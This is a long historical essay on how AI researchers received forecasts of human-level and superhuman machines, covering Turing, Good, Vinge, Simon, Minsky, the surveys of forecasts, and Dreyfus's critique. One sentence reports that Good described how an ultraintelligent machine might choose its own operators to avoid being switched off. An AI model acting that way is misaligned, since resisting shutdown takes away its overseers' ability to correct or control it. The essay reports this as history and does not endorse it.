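# How AI researchers have received predictions of superhuman machines, and why futurists are often treated as outsiders

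## Who the futurists are and what they predicted

Futurists are people known mainly for forecasting long-term technological change. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some of them have predicted that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the research field that tries to build such machines, and several of its founders made the same predictions in the 1950s and 1960s. A few decades later, a researcher who repeated them risked looking unserious. The people who became famous for repeating them often worked outside the AI community, which consists of the researchers who publish in AI and machine learning venues and their professional societies and laboratories. Since about 2023, leading researchers and the companies that build the largest systems have made such predictions again.

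### What the predictions claim

The idea of superhuman machines is as old as the field of AI. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

Turing made several claims in that short talk that people tended to conflate in later disputes, though a listener could have agreed that thinking machines were possible and still found his dates absurd. He thought a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain, provided that a brain is itself a sort of machine whose behaviour can be calculated. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and he guessed that it would need a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century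 a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would struggle to tell it from a man. He gave a far looser date for machines overtaking humanity, which he thought would almost certainly happen within a thousand years if it happened at all.

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, but surveys of researchers have defined it differently. Some have asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and others about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent might well give very different dates for the two. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a newer name for human-level AI, and it spread from a 2007 book and a conference series that began in 2008. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher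 and Severini (2025) say they have no very precise definition of AGI in mind. They mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", which is less demanding than the full range.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described much the same thing as an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual person. Muehlhauser and Salamon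 (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set a much higher standard, writing of systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole.

Good's term "intelligence explosion" refers to one hypothesis about how machines would get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Under this hypothesis, machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. Someone might expect machines to reach both levels but reject the explosion because they think getting from one to the other would take decades of ordinary engineering.

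"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. It generally means a predicted point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring it about. He listed four ways to reach such intelligence, only the first of which is a stand-alone AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge found the word in a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in Vinge's reading was still thinking of normal technical progress. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the term, means by it a fusion of human and machine intelligence.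 Muehlhauser and Salamon treat it as another name for the intelligence explosion. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories, so two people arguing about "the singularity" may well mean different things by it.

A timeline forecast is a predicted date for human-level AI or superintelligence, or a probability that it will arrive by a given date. The famous dates refer to different events, though people often compare them as if they referred to the same one.

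| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1951 | Typed answers very hard to tell from a person's | End of the twentieth century |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | Within the first third of the twenty-first century |
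| Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini report | 2005 | Fusion of human and artificial intelligence | Mid-2040s |

Vinge gave calendar years partly in response to a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims of this sort for thirty years. Vinge did not want to predict something "within thirty years" if the deadline kept moving.

People who agree that thinking machines are possible can still disagree about when they will arrive, as a workshop that Vinge describes shows. In 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation invited people to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware, but they disagreed wildly about how much hardware a mind needs. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted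 an estimate of ten to forty years until computers caught up. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. Vinge conceded that, if so, computers could be short by a factor of as much as ten billion and there might never be a singularity.

Vinge also held that if a singularity can happen, it will, because each advance offers too great a competitive advantage for anyone to hold back. Fisher and Severini call this position strong transformationalism. They contrast it with a weak form they find in Bostrom, on which superintelligence is likely if it is feasible and present trends in technology continue. An objection to inevitability therefore weakens Vinge's case much more than Bostrom's.

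### Four groups under one name

The word "futurist" covers people who had little in common. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky helped found AI as a research field, and both published predictions of when machines would have human abilities. They were not strictly futurists, since their reputations rest on their research. This section includes them for comparison because they made claims as bold as anyone's while being central to the AI community.

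Olaf Helmer and Herman Kahn, by contrast, forecast for a living. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that grew out of work for the US Air Force. Helmer, a mathematician and logician, helped invent the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Kahn, a physicist by training, wrote scenarios, first about nuclear war and later about life in the year 2000. Both men treated intelligent machines as one of many possible technologies.

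Another group, the singularity writers, includes Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction; Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University; and Kurzweil, an inventor who later took a post at Google. They based their predictions largely on the steady growth of computer power, and they were willing to describe what would happen after superhuman machines arrived. Kurzweil goes furthest, calling the singularity humanity's "destiny" and predicting that intelligence will spread from Earth and saturate the universe. Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse him of religious argument. He is also a prominent advocate of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death.

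Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and Bostrom are best known for warning of catastrophe. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the purpose of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is to reduce the risk of a disaster from an intelligence explosion. Good had already argued in 1970 that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine is small, the repercussions would be so enormous that people should start discussing safeguards. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. This kind of argument depends less on dates, so showing that Vinge's are too early does not refute it.

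Some futurists do not fit into a single group. Good opened his original paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1970, as lukeprog's excerpts show, he was explaining how such a machine might choose its own operators to avoid being switched off. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people have very little choice about building them.

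Several of the futurists had technical careers. Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he wrote his paper, and Vinge and Moravec had academic careers in computing and robotics. Yudkowsky had no such position, and Bostrom came from philosophy. A lack of technical credentials might explain some of the hostility to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it cannot explain the reception of the whole literature.

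### Boundary-work

Standing in a field involves more than credentials. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities when they address the public and politicians, rather than looking, as philosophers long had, for a feature that separates all science from everything else. He found that scientists attribute selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity, and he called this boundary-work. Research money, jobs and public belief depend on where the boundary is drawn.

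Gieryn distinguished three purposes. In expansion, scientists claim authority over subjects that another profession holds and emphasize their contrast with it. In monopolization, which others often call expulsion, they use labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur" to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists. In protection of autonomy, they keep control of their own work by blaming outsiders for its bad consequences.

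His example of expulsion is phrenology, the theory that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties and that a trained person can judge them from the bumps on a skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the public regarded its champion, George Combe, as a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies accused him of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of dispassionate inquiry, of making his theory so vague that no test could refute it, and of appealing to public opinion instead of to trained specialists. William Hamilton, a philosopher on their side, challenged Combe to produce a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already declared their contempt for it and could not judge fairly, and he compared himself with Galileo. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and he never got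 a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

The dispute was about evidence as well as power. Combe believed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists had professional interests, but they also had evidence, and Gieryn refuses to accuse them of bad faith. He also records that physiological psychologists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, who originated phrenology, but that the scientific community still did not admit Combe.

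A field's boundaries can also move back and forth. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, apply Gieryn's concept to machine learning, though their subject is research on fairness and social good, not futurists. They recount a case from nanotechnology in which early members of the field widened its definition to bring in newcomers, then narrowed it once the newcomers threatened their shared identity and resources.

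### The puzzle and two explanations

Forecasts of superhuman machines have been respectable, then disreputable, then respectable again, though in the early years they were only partly respectable. Turing told his radio audience that most scientists were contemptuous of the popular belief in mechanical brains, and he called another broadcast talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. Still, he got a hearing from eminent colleagues. He gave that talk on a discussion programme whose regular panel included a professor of mathematics and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

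In 1993 Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for a while. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attributed the warning to "scientists and experts". Fisher and Severini object that he presented a deeply divided community as united. They also quote Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, who told the US Congress that people in public and policy debates often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal".

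One explanation for these swings is that the arguments were weak. On this account, researchers were unconvinced by the extrapolations and the talk of intelligence explosions, and changed their minds when better evidence appeared. If that is right, opinion should follow the evidence, and a poor argument should fare as badly when an eminent researcher makes it as when an unknown one does. The other explanation is that the people making the predictions lacked standing. In that case, the reception of an argument should depend on who makes it, and opinion should shift when prestigious people convert, even without new evidence.

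It is hard to judge a prediction about AGI separately from the person making it. Nobody has an AGI to examine, and Fisher and Severini argue that knowledge of present systems cannot settle what a future one will be like. They think much of the disagreement therefore comes from assumptions about history and technological change, so they want to count more kinds of people as experts. When an argument is this hard to check, a busy researcher may reasonably consider who is making it. A forecaster's past failures add to the difficulty because they count against both the method and the person.

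The main events, in order:

- 1950: Turing publishes *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.
- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a research field.
- 1958–1967: Simon and Minsky publish dated forecasts.
- 1965: Good describes the ultraintelligent machine.
- 1970s and late 1980s: Two AI winters, periods in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations.
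- 1993: Vinge presents his singularity paper at a symposium with NASA sponsorship.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2009: A panel of the main American AI society meets to discuss long-term AI futures.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- 2024–2026: Leading researchers and heads of AI laboratories make timeline forecasts of their own.

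## The founders' failed forecasts and how the field remembers them

### Simon's ten years

AI's founders made the forecasts that later critics held against the field. Herbert Simon announced the best-known set on 14 November 1957, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, who worked at both the Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND. The printed version is *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

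Their main subject was management. Operations research, the use of mathematics to run organisations, had succeeded with problems that people can put into numbers and solve by a known procedure, such as scheduling a production line. Executives mostly face vaguer problems, like drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon told his audience that researchers had begun to understand how people solve such problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could now program computers to use them too.

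The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon had little evidence. One program had learned to tell an O from an A. Another, which Simon and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors, and a machine at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

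He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs in the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote.

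Simon summed up by saying that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. This last claim is the only one in the speech about human-level AI, and Simon gave no date for it. Readers can easily assume that the ten-year limit in the list just before it applies to it too.

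Chess seemed a fair test of machine intelligence at the time. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They recall that the first AI researchers expected a few great principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour, so that anyone who understood chess would understand thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years later than forecast and without the general intelligence that mastering chess was supposed to bring.

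The mathematician Richard Bellman, a colleague of Newell's at RAND, objected within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) offered would-be prophets a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) lists his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Only the first charge is about whether the forecasts were right, while the other two are about how a scientist ought to behave. Bellman made them nine years before the ten-year deadline ran out.

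Simon never retracted his predictions. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. "Some people never seem to learn," he added. He did not explain how he judged their success. *General AI and the principle of optimism*, a 2019 Acquisition Talk blog post, credits him only with the chess prediction, which came true in the 1990s.

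### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote an essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school, whose editors had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation. In the sentence that people now quote most often, he predicted that in twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do."

The surrounding passage is about jobs and relies on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Simon applied this to people and machines, and expected people to keep work that requires adapting to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some open-ended problem solving and services where customers want face-to-face contact. The economist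 Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks these predictions have held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research.

Muehlhauser takes the context as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all, but it probably doesn't justify that much doubt. People can keep a comparative advantage in a task even when machines do it better, just as the secretary keeps the typing. Simon himself separated the technical question from the economic one, opening the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His technical forecast was as bold as it sounds, and it had failed by 1980. People who quote the sentence by itself leave out his view that the workforce would still be largely human. The *Herbert A. Simon* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue of failed predictions, prints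 the sentence without the economics and dates it to 1965, which moves his deadline from 1980 to 1985.

### Minsky, Good and their doubters

Marvin Minsky's early statements were vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. By 1967 he was more confident and gave a rough deadline. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On any ordinary reading of "generation", that deadline passed in the 1990s.

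I. J. Good put numbers on his uncertainty, and he kept changing them. Muehlhauser traced four versions.

| Written in | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | About 1979, or anywhere from 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that people can set to designing better machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
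| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

In the 1962 version, Good set out the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and slightly more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine and ask it to design its successor. Good guessed the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He offered the date "for what it is worth", a hedge that seldom accompanies predictions of this kind.

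Other eminent people were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with Minsky and John McCarthy. In 1963 he discussed the worry that machines might outsmart people and take over, and called it a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". He thought good pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before about 1980. He hoped for fifteen years of fruitful partnership between people and computers before then, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

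The optimists did not always persuade their listeners, either. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who had introduced himself as no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then bet that the IBM 704, a machine of the 1950s, could read print faster than a person if programmed properly. He also thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

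Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to write down their views. Most early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level machines might come, so the surviving forecasts over-represent people who were keen to make them.

### The *Life* article

The boldest forecast attributed to any founder may not be genuine. In November 1970 the American magazine *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a feature on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reports that Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.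 Darrach says he checked the timetable with other AI researchers. Many thought it a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, accused Darrach of inventing quotations and describing things he had never seen. In Darrach's opening scene, the robot rolls down a corridor, looks into each room and works out how to push a block off a platform. Raphael said his team was switching computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything.

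Much else in the piece is wrong. Darrach misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He claims that with the right equipment Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, deciding for itself where to lay plank bridges over crevices. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely navigate straight corridors.

None of this proves that Minsky didn't make the prediction. He had an obvious motive for denying it once the eight years were up, although he first denied it when they had barely started. Muehlhauser never found a copy of the rebuttal and was still asking for one in 2016. Minsky's denial is somewhat more plausible because three years earlier he had given a timescale of a generation. Another passage in the article also supports him, if Darrach's reporting can be trusted. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun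 a two-year project to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert explained that it takes a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch". It would be odd for Minsky to start such a project if he expected a machine to be reading Shakespeare by 1973.

People still repeat the quotation despite the denial. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* lists it as a closed case that expired in 1978. A web page, *This week in The History of AI*, repeats it and misnames the robot "Shakey the Dog". Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite the article in the opening paragraph of *How We're Predicting AI*, a systematic study of AI forecasts, as an example of someone claiming that AI is just around the corner.

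The quotation lasts because it is short, it comes with a famous name and a deadline, and anyone can check that the deadline passed. The denial is in a letter that nobody seems able to produce and in books that few people who quote the line are likely to have read. Minsky also did make confident forecasts, so the quotation sounds like him even if it is fake.

### Five to 500 years

Minsky later said that his actual view in those years was the realistic one expressed in a remark by McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In the earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser could find, from 1977, McCarthy says that the field needs conceptual breakthroughs and that "what you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He wanted the Einsteins first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". A year later a reporter attributed the same range to him for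 domestic robots, and in 1981 Minsky quoted him as saying four to 400 years.

This is nearly useless as a forecast, since nobody in the room would live long enough to see it proved wrong, but McCarthy had a serious point. He thought AI needed a new idea, and people have little ability to predict when someone will have one, though they can estimate fairly well how long a known job will take.

McCarthy may not have held this view from the start. According to Moravec, when McCarthy set up his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. In 2006 McCarthy said the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than its organisers had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's. If so, McCarthy's wide range reflects a change of mind,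 and Minsky may have been attributing a later view to his younger self.

### What Michie's respondents thought

In 1972 somebody finally asked a larger group. The British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, and published the results in 1973. He asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

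Accounts differ on how many people that was. Muehlhauser quotes a description of "sixty-seven" computer scientists, but Grace (2015) counts 63 in *Michie and overoptimism*, a short analysis for the research group AI Impacts. The percentages fit neither total, because no whole number of people out of 63 rounds to 42% and none out of 67 rounds to 32%. Perhaps Michie approached 67 people and four skipped this question. The difference is too small to affect what the survey means.

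The survey's results are hard to reconcile with the story that all early researchers expected thinking machines within a couple of decades. Almost three-quarters of the respondents put them more than 20 years away. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, further ahead than the median in nearly all the later surveys that Grace compared it with. When she wrote in 2015, events had not yet proved the great majority of respondents wrong. The 50-year mark has since passed, but the largest group had chosen a later date.

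Michie's survey offered about five options, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 might have ticked 50. He apparently did not ask people how confident they were. By 1972, researchers had also had sixteen years since Dartmouth to become disappointed, so we cannot tell from their answers what they would have said in 1960. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks most researchers had realised how hard the problem was by the early to mid 1970s. Grace thinks they soon arrived at something like present-day views.

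Michie's figures also show that a collection of quotations can be misleading. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares his respondents with six early public statements and finds the respondents more pessimistic. Quotations can overrepresent optimists, because people who expect little progress for 50 years seldom make public statements about it.

### Counting the forecasts

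Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known attempt to replace anecdotes with data. Both worked for organisations that took superhuman machines seriously, Armstrong at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the institute that Yudkowsky had helped to found. Two researchers at Sotala's institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines.

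Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker machine or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He used his judgement to interpret phrases such as "during this century". He also labelled every forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

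He and Sotala had reasons to expect the forecasts to be poor before they looked at them. Psychologists have found that experts do well on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. AI forecasters, unlike chess players, get almost no such feedback. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached some level of power. They gave no argument that it could do without the new ideas McCarthy had in mind when he mentioned the Einsteins.

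The experts' predicted dates varied widely and were often fifty years apart. Still, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Graphs of the two groups' forecasts looked almost identical, and so did a graph of the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody stands out as an expert on when AI will arrive.

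Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated in 2007 under the influence of Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The law attributes a forecast to the forecaster's fear of dying, so anyone who accepts it can dismiss the date without considering the argument for it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This contradicts the law as they stated it, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking, since someone hoping to be saved could also predict a date twenty years before their expected death.

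The other results are weaker than the conclusion drawn from them. Two-thirds of the expert forecasts fall outside the famous cluster, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the cluster weak evidence of a preference. Experts and non-experts who name similar dates might be reasoning in the same way, or the non-experts might be repeating what they have heard from experts. AI Impacts points out a flaw in the comparison with failures, which sets failed predictions beside all predictions rather than old ones beside new ones. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had come by then, so the failed group excludes everyone who had named a distant year. The comparison therefore leaves open whether forecasters had changed their habits.

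Grace also found that the collection lists Michie's survey as a single prediction and then, apparently by accident, lists it again under the names of two researchers who had only discussed it. The survey's sixty-odd fairly cautious scientists therefore carry about as much weight as two individual guesses.

### Whose forecasts they were

Muehlhauser's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns where the searchers looked. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection by the group each forecaster belonged to. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s on mailing lists about transhumanism and the singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 from everyone else.

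Those numbers add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser also says the three named groups supply about 70% of the forecasts. Their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the 29 should most likely be 19.

The people who assembled the collection worked for Yudkowsky's institute, which had created the website LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Yudkowsky had also contributed heavily to one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser complains that they found the predictions that were easy for them to find. If they had moved in machine learning circles, they might have found quite different dates. Kruel's interviewees were at least varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, but they gave dates because he asked for them.

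Much of the cluster of forecasts at 16 to 25 years therefore reflects the views of a few dozen futurists and the people they talked to, though people commonly cite it as evidence that AI researchers promise success in twenty years whatever the decade. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the searchers found only three individual forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on projected growth in computer power. There may well be more, since Muehlhauser came across several forecasts missing from the collection in his own reading. But if the collection is even roughly complete, most researchers said nothing in public about dates in those two decades.

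### An argument against any date

Both the futurists and their critics kept the founders' forecasts in circulation. Alan Bundy, who taught AI at Edinburgh, included Simon's four predictions in his course notes. From there they reached a transhumanist mailing list. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) recommended them to the list as "useful and fun" because its members were making so many predictions themselves.

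The usual argument is that people have oversold AI before, so today's predicted dates are probably too early as well. Rodney Brooks, who had worked on robots and computer vision for decades, argued this forcefully in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018). He was tired of journalists who thought that human-level AI was a new goal. Thousands of researchers had been working on it for 62 years, he wrote, and "We are not at any sudden inflection point." He warned reporters not to come back in ten years asking where the promised machine was, because it was not coming any time soon.

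He has a point about the press, since a new name for an old ambition is no sign of progress. But 62 years of failure is a poor guide to dates, because someone could make the same argument the year before success. "Not any time soon" is also a forecast, and it comes from the same kind of expert judgement that performed so badly in Armstrong and Sotala's data. They thought their findings called for much more uncertainty about any date, which applies equally to claims that success will or won't come in the next decade.

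The early failures did little harm to the people responsible for them, because their other work was good enough to outweigh a bad forecast. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967. He and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics three years later. Later forecasters faced the consequences instead. When Vinge named his dates in 1993, he was responding to Platt's jibe about thirty years of such claims, most of which other people had made.

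## Outside critics, lost funding and the habit of caution

### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known outsider to anger the early AI researchers, was a pessimist. He taught philosophy at MIT and drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people understand the world mostly by living and acting in it, and seldom by applying rules to facts. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer delayed Dreyfus's paper until he decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to hold it back.

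Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by asking how Simon's ten-year predictions were coming along with two years to go. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority in the field, had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that Pappus had apparently given the same proof in about AD 300.

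In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their unfinished chess program as "good in the opening". At a meeting of philosophers the next year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that chess machines could answer a master with textbook moves into the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines already played well. In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

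Dreyfus found quick successes followed by unexpected trouble elsewhere too. Translation had cost the most, with five US government agencies spending about $16 million on it in ten years. He quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had solved many problems in the first year and believed a working system was close, but that these were the easy problems and the hard ones remained.

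This mistake later became known as the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus credited to Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they see a simple system succeed and assume that they are on the way to an intelligent one. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of AI research, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered in 1965 that, by that standard, someone who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon.

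The image of climbing doesn't show that early progress in AI will stall, since some first steps do lead all the way. Dreyfus looked for evidence that it would stall in transcripts of people thinking aloud. One chess player begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then works through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called working through moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but it didn't explain how the player had noticed the undefended piece, a rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves believed that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have examined every possibility. Dreyfus also doubted that he had searched unconsciously, because it would be odd for someone with a fast and accurate unconscious search to stop at the rook and finish the job slowly and consciously.

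Dreyfus concluded that a vague awareness of the whole board drew the player's attention to the promising part. He called this "fringe consciousness," after a phrase of William James's. He thought people, unlike programs, could also tell what was essential in a problem from what was incidental, and could tolerate ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning.

Dreyfus concluded from this that computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but could do little with complex formal problems such as chess, and nothing with everyday activities such as understanding ordinary language. Important advances there would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He therefore left open the possibility that some machine might one day be intelligent. For the time being, he recommended that people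 and machines work together, with a chess player spotting where to look and a machine working through the moves. This proposal was close to Licklider's.

Dreyfus was also rude. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He said early success had "blinded" them, and he accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping quiet while their chess program lost.

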